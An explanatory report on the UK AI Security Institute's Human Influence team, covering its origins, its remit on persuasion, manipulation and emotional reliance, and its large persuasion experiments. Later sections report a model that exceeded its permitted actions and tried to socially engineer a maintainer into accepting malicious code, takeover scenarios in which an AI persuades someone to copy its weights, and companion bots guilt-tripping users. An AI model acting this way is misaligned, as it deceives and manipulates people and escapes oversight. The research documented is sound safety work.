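# The Human Influence team of the UK AI Security Institute: origins, remit and place in the institute

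## From societal impacts to human influence, 2023 to 2025

The Human Influence team is a research group inside the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body based in London. It studies how advanced AI systems change what people believe, feel and do. Much of its work consists of controlled experiments in which large numbers of people talk to an AI system and researchers measure the effect on them. The subjects range from political persuasion to the emotional attachments that some users form with chatbots. AISI listed Human Influence among its research areas in May 2025, but the work had begun earlier under the heading "societal impacts", alongside research on bias and discrimination. The research on influence continued after the government dropped bias from the institute's remit in February 2025.

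AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to assess the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. When the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a name it kept until 14 February 2025. The institute is still part of DSIT. It does research and tests AI models, some of them before release, but it does not regulate. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that the institute would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for anyone's decision to release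 one. The government's position had changed little by July 2025, when Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a parliamentary question about giving AISI statutory powers by saying that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems.

### Where influence stood in the founding paper

DSIT set four priorities for the institute's early evaluations, and three of them covered influence on people. "Dual-use capabilities" included human persuasion and large-scale disinformation campaigns, alongside cybercrime, biology, chemistry and the acquisition of weapons. The worry there is that a malicious person could use a model as a tool. "Societal impacts" included manipulation and persuasion, along with psychological impacts, privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. These harms do not require malicious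 intent, and DSIT expected them to grow because more of society would be using AI. "Loss of control" included a system's ability to deceive its human operators and its ability to copy itself. The fourth priority was the security of AI systems and their safeguards.

In effect, DSIT sorted influence by who or what was behind it. This is a reasonable way to plan for different disasters but a less obvious way to organise research, because persuading someone of a falsehood takes much the same skill, and would be measured by much the same experiment, whether a fraudster, a company or the model itself set the aim. In 2023 no single part of the plan was responsible for that experiment. DSIT did recognise that measurement would be difficult. Its suggested projects included work on evaluations for "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of AI on society and a search for ways to reduce the filter bubbles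 that personalised assistants might create.

### The first staff and the first studies

The societal impacts work started with two secondees, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who the Frontier AI Taskforce announced in September 2023 would help develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. They had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on new ways of governing technology. In its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, to work on safety infrastructure and the evaluation of societal impacts. Chowdhury had led a large public exercise in testing generative AI for faults at that year's DEFCON and had earlier run Twitter's machine-learning ethics team.

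This arrangement lasted about three months. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote on 5 February that the institute and Chowdhury would find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that Chowdhury could concentrate on other projects. He also announced that Christopher Summerfield, professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the societal impacts work as a research director. Summerfield's college, Wadham, had already published the news on 23 January in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute was also recruiting more widely for experiments on people, so the turn towards such work may not date from his appointment. An undated early advertisement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research*, was for someone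 to help lead studies of how AI affects its users psychologically.

The institute's first published results under this heading were about bias. Government staff had prepared them as a demonstration for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the institute published them on 9 February 2024 in a paper on its approach to evaluations (AI Safety Institute, 2024). One part repeated an earlier academic study of image generators, using the same prompts on a newer and wider range of models. Image quality had improved since the earlier study, but the stereotypes persisted.

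In the other part, which was new, researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different school interests, hobbies and personalities, and varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. They set up a language model as the teenager's "friend", as some existing apps do, and had it recommend a main career based on what it had supposedly learned during the friendship. They chose careers because the harm from bad career advice can be measured in lost earnings. In the example AISI reported, the teenager liked French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When they were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

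That is a very large gap, but it comes from one profile and one unnamed model, and AISI said its summit demonstrations were not meant as robust evaluations research. AISI presented the test as part of an inquiry into how far language models can influence people "at scale and in harmful ways", but no teenager took part, so the test measured only the advice and not whether anyone would follow it. In the same paper, AISI wrote that it wanted to ground such evaluations in realistic user behaviour, that it was developing user studies along with rules for ethics and data protection, and that it would focus particularly on "psychological and epistemic impacts". Epistemic impacts are effects on what people believe and know, and on how they come to believe it. These plans, published a year before the change of name, are already close to a description of what the Human Influence team does.

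The February 2024 paper kept some of the 2023 division of topics. It defined AISI's societal impacts workstream partly by "the extent to which people are affected by interacting with such systems", but placed the ability of an AI system to persuade or deceive humans under autonomous systems. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, Hogarth described the institute's first technical results, from tests of public models in cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Societal impacts was the only one of the four February workstreams missing. That may be simply because studies with human participants take longer to set up than question sets that a computer can mark. By the institute's first anniversary, *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, listed impacts on society among the subjects of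 its evaluation suites. It also gave the use of AI "to persuade and manipulate populations" as one of three examples of a risk that AISI existed to measure.

### The survey on humanlike chatbots

AISI's first published research on how people regard AI systems was an opinion survey. In March 2024 the institute and the polling company Deltapoll asked 1,583 UK adults to respond to statements about chatbots on a seven-point scale. The statements covered whether a chatbot should reveal that it is not human, whether it may express feelings, whether people may form relationships with it, how formal it should be, and whether it can be blamed. Because people tend to agree with survey statements, half of the sample saw each statement in one form and half saw it reversed, and the researchers then reversed the scoring for one form so that they could compare the answers. They excluded people who answered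 "neither / don't know" to every statement or could not say whether they had used a chatbot, and weighted the answers of the remaining 1,498 to match the census.

The AI Security Institute posted the results in *Should AI systems behave like people?* that September. Opinion was firmest on relationships. About 65% of respondents opposed people forming relationships with AI, even where this might ease loneliness, while 17% did not, and 69% wanted to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit output. 61% objected to a chatbot expressing joy or loneliness and 19% were content with it, but only 26% objected to a stock phrase such as "happy to help". In customer service, 68% wanted it made clear whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. Respondents were less sure about realism in general, with 31% agreeing that chatbots should behave as realistically as possible and 46% disagreeing.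 Swearing and slang were opposed by 64%. Respondents mostly answered "neither / don't know" to questions about blame.

Younger people and people who had used chatbots were more relaxed on several of these points. The findings may therefore become outdated, since far more people use chatbots now than in March 2024. The survey dealt only with text, and AISI noted that voice systems might produce different answers and that attitudes might shift as the technology did. Because it asked about opinions, the survey also could not show whether people who disapproved of emotional bonds with chatbots formed them anyway. It did provide some public backing for treating humanlike behaviour as a safety question. One motive the researchers gave was that they did not want scientists and officials alone to decide what counts as safe behaviour in an AI system.

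### The change of name and the quarrel over bias

By early 2025 Labour had replaced the Conservative government that founded the institute. On 14 February the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release of the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name was to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start.

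These statements are all hard to reconcile. Ministers had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's priorities in 2023, and its researchers had then built a bias test and shown it to an international summit. Sunak had promised that the institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle went further ten days later, when his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the new name as a better reflection of "the priorities they have always focussed on".

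The minister's version does have some support. Bias was one item in a long list under one of four priorities. It is also less visible in what the institute said about this work after the February 2024 paper, in which AISI announced its turn to psychological and epistemic effects. An undated advertisement for jobs on Summerfield's "Societal Impacts" team, from when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, gave the core topics as criminal uses of AI, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Another early advertisement still mentioned unequal outcomes. The work had therefore probably been moving away from bias before any minister ruled it out, but the word "always" in the minister's version is wrong.

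Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with AI and society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias cut from the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He did not dispute that national security risks need attention, but said that AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment still needed study and that it was unclear who would now do it. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports his argument at greater length. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

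The AI Now Institute, an American research group, did not mention bias in its statement. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who had led a cybersecurity partner's work with the Taskforce in 2023, was worried about the new closeness to defence. Khlaaf argued that frontier models have security vulnerabilities and can leak sensitive training data, so a superficial check "under the banner of security" might lead to their military use before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. The government had announced a partnership between its Sovereign AI unit and the AI company Anthropic that same day.

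Kyle said that other parts of the department dealt with bias. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) named two programmes: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is about adopting AI responsibly across the economy. Both programmes concern bias in some form, but they only partly answer Birtwistle's question, because Kyle did not say that either would test frontier models for bias, as AISI had done with the career advice.

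The press release and Kyle's statement and letter do not mention persuasion, manipulation or emotional attachment. The closest they come is Kyle's promise of protection from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". A reader in February 2025 could reasonably have wondered whether a security institute would keep studying how lonely people use chatbots.

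### Human Influence in the 2025 agenda

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* dates from early May 2025, and on 6 May the trade association techUK (2025) covered the institute's work on manipulation of opinion. The agenda named six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Human influence covered manipulation, persuasion, deception and influence too subtle for people to notice, bringing together most of what DSIT had spread over three headings in 2023. Societal resilience covered the effects of AI spreading through the economy and public life, such as shocks to the labour market or markets unsettled by interacting AI agents. It also had a forerunner, a programme the government announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

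AISI does not seem to have published when or why it created the Human Influence team, but it is a fairly safe inference that the team grew out of the societal impacts work. In the agenda, AISI marked Societal Resilience as a new activity for 2025 but did not mark Human Influence as new. It presented the survey on humanlike chatbots as an example of Human Influence research. It also listed a future project on whether people who take advice from AI on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. The 2023 bias test had the same setting, but it measured bias and did not involve human users. The earlier advertisement for Summerfield's team invited recruits to study whether AI can change people's political and social views, and persuasion became one of the main subjects of the later work. Some of the same people were also involved. Summerfield stayed on as a research director after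 the change of name. Hannah Rose Kirk, whom the institute thanked for comments on the survey post, went on to lead its month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, according to *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk AISI's Anna Gausen (2025) gave to alignment researchers.

The "Human Influence" tag on the AI Security Institute's survey post of 25 September 2024 is weak evidence that a team of that name existed by then. The institute edited its old posts after February 2025 to add a note about its change of name, and it could have added the tag later too. The next post with the same tag is dated 30 September 2025.

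The AI Security Institute also kept using the name Societal Impacts. In mid-2026 it advertised a post in the Human Influence team, with a deadline of 1 June, and a *Research Engineer* post in the "Societal Impacts team", with a deadline of 21 June. The Societal Impacts team's topics were still crime, trust in information, wellbeing and social engineering. According to *Strategy & Delivery Adviser*, an undated notice the institute published after the rename, the Societal Impacts team studies how AI influences "what people believe, decide, and do". Both names were therefore in use, and Human Influence looks like a name for one part of the broader Societal Impacts work.

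## What the remit covers: persuasion, manipulation, deception and emotional reliance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has described the Human Influence team's work mainly in its research agenda of May 2025 and in an advertisement for a research assistant with a deadline of 1 June 2026. In the agenda, AISI organised the work around three risks. The first, "overt persuasion, deception and manipulation", covers deliberate attempts to influence individuals that reduce their autonomy of thought or action. The second, "para-social relationships", covers one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems or virtual characters, which can leave users open to manipulation. The third, "imperceptible influence", covers steering people's thoughts, feelings or behaviour without their noticing, for commercial or political ends.

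The 2026 advertisement, AISI's *Research Assistant*, lists topics instead of the three risks. Besides persuasion, manipulation and deception, they include advice-giving, theory of mind (the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants), anthropomorphism, sycophancy and "socioaffective" relationships, meaning social and emotional bonds between people and AI systems.

The list was a smaller expansion than it looks. The agenda's plans for future research already included theory of mind, relationship-seeking models and the project on advice, and the survey on humanlike chatbots had covered anthropomorphism. Only sycophancy has no obvious counterpart in the agenda or the survey. The same list appears in an earlier advertisement, AISI's *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence*, which closed on 8 September. The year was evidently 2025, because AISI described the team's large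 persuasion study as recently finished.

Two changes of wording matter more. In the agenda, the harm was a loss of autonomy, and emotional bonds were a concern because they made manipulation easier. Wellbeing came up only in the plan to study advice. By 2026 AISI was describing the team's purpose as identifying risks to "human agency and wellbeing", so a chatbot that made its users lonelier would count even if it never manipulated them. The team's task had also grown from "informing" mitigation strategies, in the 2025 residency notice, to developing them. The newer wording comes from a job advertisement, not a policy document, and its writer may not have weighed every verb. But the team's output fits it. In April 2026 AISI announced a paper on reducing sycophancy, which found that the way users phrase their input affects how sycophantic a model is.

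### What counts as influence

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) gives the shortest statement of the team's question: "what can AI get people to do?" In the earlier talk to alignment researchers, Gausen had also included beliefs and feelings, defining influence as when an AI system convinces someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have.

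This definition depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system. An experiment can estimate the difference by giving some participants no persuasive conversation, but only for groups, because nobody can observe what a particular person would otherwise have believed. The word "convinces" is slightly too narrow for the remit, and "leads" would fit better. Someone who grows attached to a chatbot has not accepted an argument, and influence that people do not notice works without convincing them of anything.

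Gausen divides the ability to influence people into three capabilities. Deception is deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Persuasion is directly convincing a user to adopt a belief or take an action. Relationship-seeking is producing output that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. These capabilities often work together. For example, a system might lie to persuade someone, or use its rapport with them to argue more effectively.

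Persuasion, manipulation and deception describe what a model does. Emotional reliance is a condition of the user, who has come to depend on an AI system for comfort or company, and a relationship-seeking model may or may not produce it. Psychologists have not settled how to describe this condition. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that such bonds can be personally meaningful, but found that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The published summary of Gausen's talk refers to "addiction-like patterns" among users, but "reliance" is the safer word given the review's findings.

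Anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to a machine, is also something users do, though designers can encourage it with a name, a voice or the word "I". It can become deception when people do not know they are talking to a machine. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that such users may share sensitive information more freely and trust advice too much.

A sycophantic model shifts its answers towards the user's opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. Gausen's definition covers this only awkwardly, because when a chatbot confirms a user's mistaken belief, the user still believes what they did before. The chatbot has influenced them only if they would otherwise have changed their mind. Theory of mind is a skill that could help a system deceive or persuade, and advice-giving is a setting in which it might do so, but neither is itself a kind of influence.

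### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Gausen's three capabilities do not include manipulation, and AISI used the word throughout the agenda's pages on human influence without defining it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives a fuller account. It uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion changes or reinforces people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation has the same aim but exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making.

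Manipulation can bypass a person's reason by working below their awareness, or counter it by stirring up an emotion they are aware of but that conflicts with their judgement. Deception is a special case in which the manipulator plants a false belief. Manipulation can also work without any falsehood, for example by playing on someone's guilt. Because these definitions include reinforcing a belief, they cover the sycophantic chatbot more easily than Gausen's definition does.

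El-Sayed and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. "Process harm" is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy, whatever happens afterwards. "Outcome harm" results from the new belief or action, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, a system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. The researchers focus on process harm, partly because people agree about it more readily than about outcome harm, which depends on the individual. Counting calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

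Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, kept this scheme and distinguished manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options appear. They contrasted their approach with the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Experimenters cannot ethically inflict real harm on participants, and before a model's release, developers can observe its behaviour most reliably. The researchers therefore measured both the process, as how often a model used manipulative cues, and a mild version of the outcome, as how far participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change, so counting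 cues is a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, ties manipulation more closely to deception than DeepMind's researchers do. In Simon's account, persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, uses "persuasion" for a loose family of abilities that includes deception, relationship-building and capturing people's attention. This suits someone asking how powerful AI systems might become, but it does not separate harmful influence from other kinds.

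### Telling harmful influence from the rest

Gausen's definition also covers good teaching, since a pupil leaves a physics lesson with beliefs they would not otherwise have held. Gausen does not claim that all influence is harmful, and the definition works well enough as a statement of what to measure. Identifying harmful influence requires a further test. The agenda's test was loss of autonomy, and the 2026 advertisement's was risk to agency and wellbeing. DeepMind's researchers ask whether the system bypassed the person's reasoning.

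Suppose a chatbot talks a smoker into quitting, using only true facts. This is influence under Gausen's definition, and the capability involved is persuasion. It passes all the tests, since the smoker has made a better-informed decision and will probably be healthier. The case is harder to judge if the chatbot picks its facts selectively or dwells on the most frightening ones. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking and fearmongering among the features that can make AI output manipulative. They also give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise while shaming a client about their body, and they accept that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that prompting models to use more facts and evidence made them more persuasive but less accurate. Persuasion that looks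 rational to the user may therefore rest partly on false information.

Some AI companions plead with their users not to leave. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Companions claimed to need the user's care and begged for love, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common this behaviour is.

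In Gausen's terms the bot is relationship-seeking. The user can see the plea, so its influence is not imperceptible, but it is still manipulation in DeepMind's sense because it uses pity or guilt to work against the user's own judgement that it is time to go. It may also be deception. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot have emotions or bonds, so a bot that says it needs someone gives a false impression. Hiniker calls such designs "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", which exploit the human impulse to look after relationships, benefiting the product to the user's detriment. The bot clearly fails the autonomy test. Its effect on wellbeing is less clear, because a lonely user might feel better that evening for staying but worse after doing so for a year.

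An assistant that includes an undisclosed paid recommendation in its advice comes closest to what AISI called imperceptible influence. For example, a user might ask which savings account to open, and the assistant might recommend one from a bank that has paid for the mention. Everything in the answer may be true, so whether this is deception in Gausen's sense depends on whether silence about the payment counts as misinforming. DeepMind's definition is easier to apply, because Akbulut and colleagues require rational persuasion to have transparent goals. The assistant also fails the autonomy test, because the user has lost some control over the decision. But it could pass a test of wellbeing alone, because the savings account may be perfectly good.

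Users cannot count on resisting hidden steering that runs against their interests. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised experiment with 233 participants, covering financial decisions such as purchases and emotional ones such as how to resolve a conflict. They concluded that AI systems can manipulate people's decisions.

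In these cases the agenda's autonomy test and DeepMind's process test give nearly the same results. AISI does not say whether "agency" means much the same as autonomy. If it does, "agency and wellbeing" roughly covers both process harm and outcome harm. This wider test includes harms that the agenda's test would miss, such as honest but bad advice, but it is harder for a government body to apply. Officials can find that an app deceived its users without deciding how those users ought to live, but they would have to decide that before concluding that a contented user would be better off without a companion bot.

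### Why a security institute studies influence

Once the government had narrowed the institute's focus to security, research on persuasion and companionship needed a security argument, which the agenda gives briefly. People are delegating more decisions to AI systems, and those systems may be able to steer them. Steering people at scale could cause social instability. Influencing a person can also be a step in other threats, such as cyber-attacks and loss of control.

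AISI gave no figures in the agenda for the growth in delegation. That growth is probably the least controversial premise, although asking a chatbot for advice differs from handing over a decision. The team has since studied how people use and follow such advice.

The best-supported premise is that AI systems can steer people, at least under controlled conditions. AISI's persuasion experiments had over 76,000 participants, and AISI now says that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. Akbulut and colleagues found changes in behaviour as well as belief. Much less is known about what happens outside experiments. AISI noted that persuasion worked best in sustained, information-dense conversations, which people may not choose to have in ordinary life. Simon thinks it may be harder to turn this ability into real-world influence, and Linch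 thinks current systems beat professionals in the laboratory but probably not outside it.

The idea that AI could destabilise society by steering individuals is mostly conjecture. In December 2025 AISI wrote that there was little evidence of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. A year later it cited reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get IT jobs at Western companies, extremists using it to expand recruitment, and influence operations using it to produce content quickly in many languages. AISI acknowledged that such examples do not show how effective the influence is. Even if it were effective, its effects on society would be hard to predict. A small average shift in opinion could decide a close election, but rival campaigns with the same tools might cancel each other out.

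AISI's own testing provides some direct evidence of social engineering. AISI says that in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cyber-security challenge went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This appears to be the same incident AISI reported in October, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other software depends on). A single incident cannot show how often models would try this or how often they would succeed, but the threat is more than hypothetical because the model made the attempt without authorisation.

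The connection to loss of control is more speculative. Gausen calls influence "foundational" because a person can be the weak link in many other dangers, for instance if an AI system persuades someone to help it copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's control. In its agenda, AISI likewise described reading people's intentions and manipulating them as a critical link in the chain of risk. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) goes further, arguing that superhuman manipulation would be central to many of the most likely early ways for AI systems to seize control. Linch accepts that AI manipulation is still within the human range, so the argument depends on a forecast. It also depends on people remaining an obstacle, since a system that could break into the relevant computers unaided might have little need to persuade anyone.

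The security argument fits some parts of the remit better than others. It covers emotional bonds where they make users easier to manipulate, as in the agenda, but a person who is lonelier after months with a chatbot is not a threat to national security. Gausen makes a separate argument that covers harm to individuals, saying the research is urgent because there are already reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories involving AI influence. Gausen also said that understanding of the causal links in such cases was "still quite immature".

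## How the remit becomes research: experiments with people

Gausen lists five main ways to measure AI influence, in rising order of cost and complexity. In refusal benchmarks, researchers send a model a set of requests and count how often it agrees to influence someone in ways it should not. In automated multi-turn evaluations, a second AI system plays the user so that researchers can see whether the behaviour emerges over a conversation. In red-teaming, experts try to provoke the behaviour. In usage monitoring, researchers examine chat logs from released products. The last method is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), in which researchers assign people to different conditions by chance and compare the outcomes.

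Gausen says that automated tests are the most common because researchers can run them regularly. But they mostly examine the model's side of the conversation, and the effect on the user also depends on the person, the length of use and the setting. An argument that persuades an undecided voter may have no effect on a committed one, and a chatbot that seems harmless on the first day may affect its user differently after a month. For these reasons the team regards randomised controlled trials as the "gold standard". Their main drawback is that they are slow. The team's largest persuasion experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and appeared in a journal that December, by which time developers had released newer models.

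Outside evidence supports the point about context. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) scripted a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks in which the user gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Four of the six models met standards set by mental health support workers in 26–59% of conversations when all five hints came in one message, but in only 3–6% when the user scattered them through the conversation. Two Claude models did much better, but they also did worse with scattered hints. A test in which the user states the problem plainly can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

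An invented example shows how a persuasion trial measures an effect. Suppose 1,000 people rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree that their town should ban cars from its centre, and the average is 50. A computer randomly assigns half of them to a chatbot that argues for the ban (the treatment group) and half to one that chats about gardening (the control group). Afterwards the treatment group averages 59 and the control group 51, so the effect is 8 points. Without the control group, the researchers would have reported 9. An average effect of 8 could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in five moved by 40 and the rest not at all.

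*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that randomly assigning people to a conversation identifies the effect of the assignment, but that identifying the effect of what the conversation contained requires further assumptions. In the paper's example, a therapist and an internet troll who both get a chatbot set up for an uncivil discussion would probably have very different conversations with it.

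### Persuasion

The team's main persuasion study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), which *Science* published on 4 December 2025. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements, talked to one of 19 language models and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

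Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on opinion. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8 points, although the researchers believed the two were the same size.

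The researchers also did their own post-training, in which they trained a "reward model" to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive system without going through a large AI company, whose safeguards might hinder it.

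The instructions given to the model also made a difference. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalised propaganda.

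Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is the amount of information. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. This is weaker evidence than the results for prompts, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could have made them more persuasive.

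Gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. The researchers used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under other prompts but 62% under the fact-heavy one. However, false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the combination of conditions they estimated to be most persuasive, the effect was about 16 points, or 26.5 among people initially opposed, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

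### From paid conversations to ordinary life

These participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers chose the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to have such conversations outside a survey a "critical bottleneck". Usage data suggest that most people do not use chatbots for debate. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing make up 89.5% of users' messages in political conversations with AI.

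The team's study of voters, which it reported in September 2025, looked at more ordinary chatbot use. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The researchers then ran two randomised trials and found that researching political issues with a chatbot improved people's knowledge almost exactly as much as searching the internet. Both increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation. This result does not conflict with the persuasion study, in which chatbots were instructed to win an argument rather than answer questions. AISI also noted that other studies had found larger effects on belief in misinformation.

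It is also unclear whether people who change their answers on a survey will act differently. In April 2026 the team published *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments that measured actions as well as opinions. AI systems asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, gave a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the campaign. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

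This is good evidence that AI can change behaviour, but the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing minds but the worst of eight at getting people to sign, although it still added 16 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. A technique's effect on attitudes may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The researchers also point out that signing a petition takes little effort, and that these participants too were paid for their attention.

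The team's most demanding comparison came in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat ordinary Prolific users by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and were paid to prepare. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to human length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. This fits the idea that AI persuades mostly by supplying a lot of information quickly.

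In the last of these experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21p over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by less than 7p.

The effects fade, but not completely. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers followed up with participants from the expert comparison, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinion, or an effect on donations from either the AI or the humans.

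Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They accept that people who would never sign up for such a study might respond differently, although the AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. They also accept that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. But they cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, which makes the experimental setting less artificial than it was. Little is known about how many people would stay in such a conversation for 14 minutes, the median in the experiments on opinion, without being paid.

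### Emotional reliance

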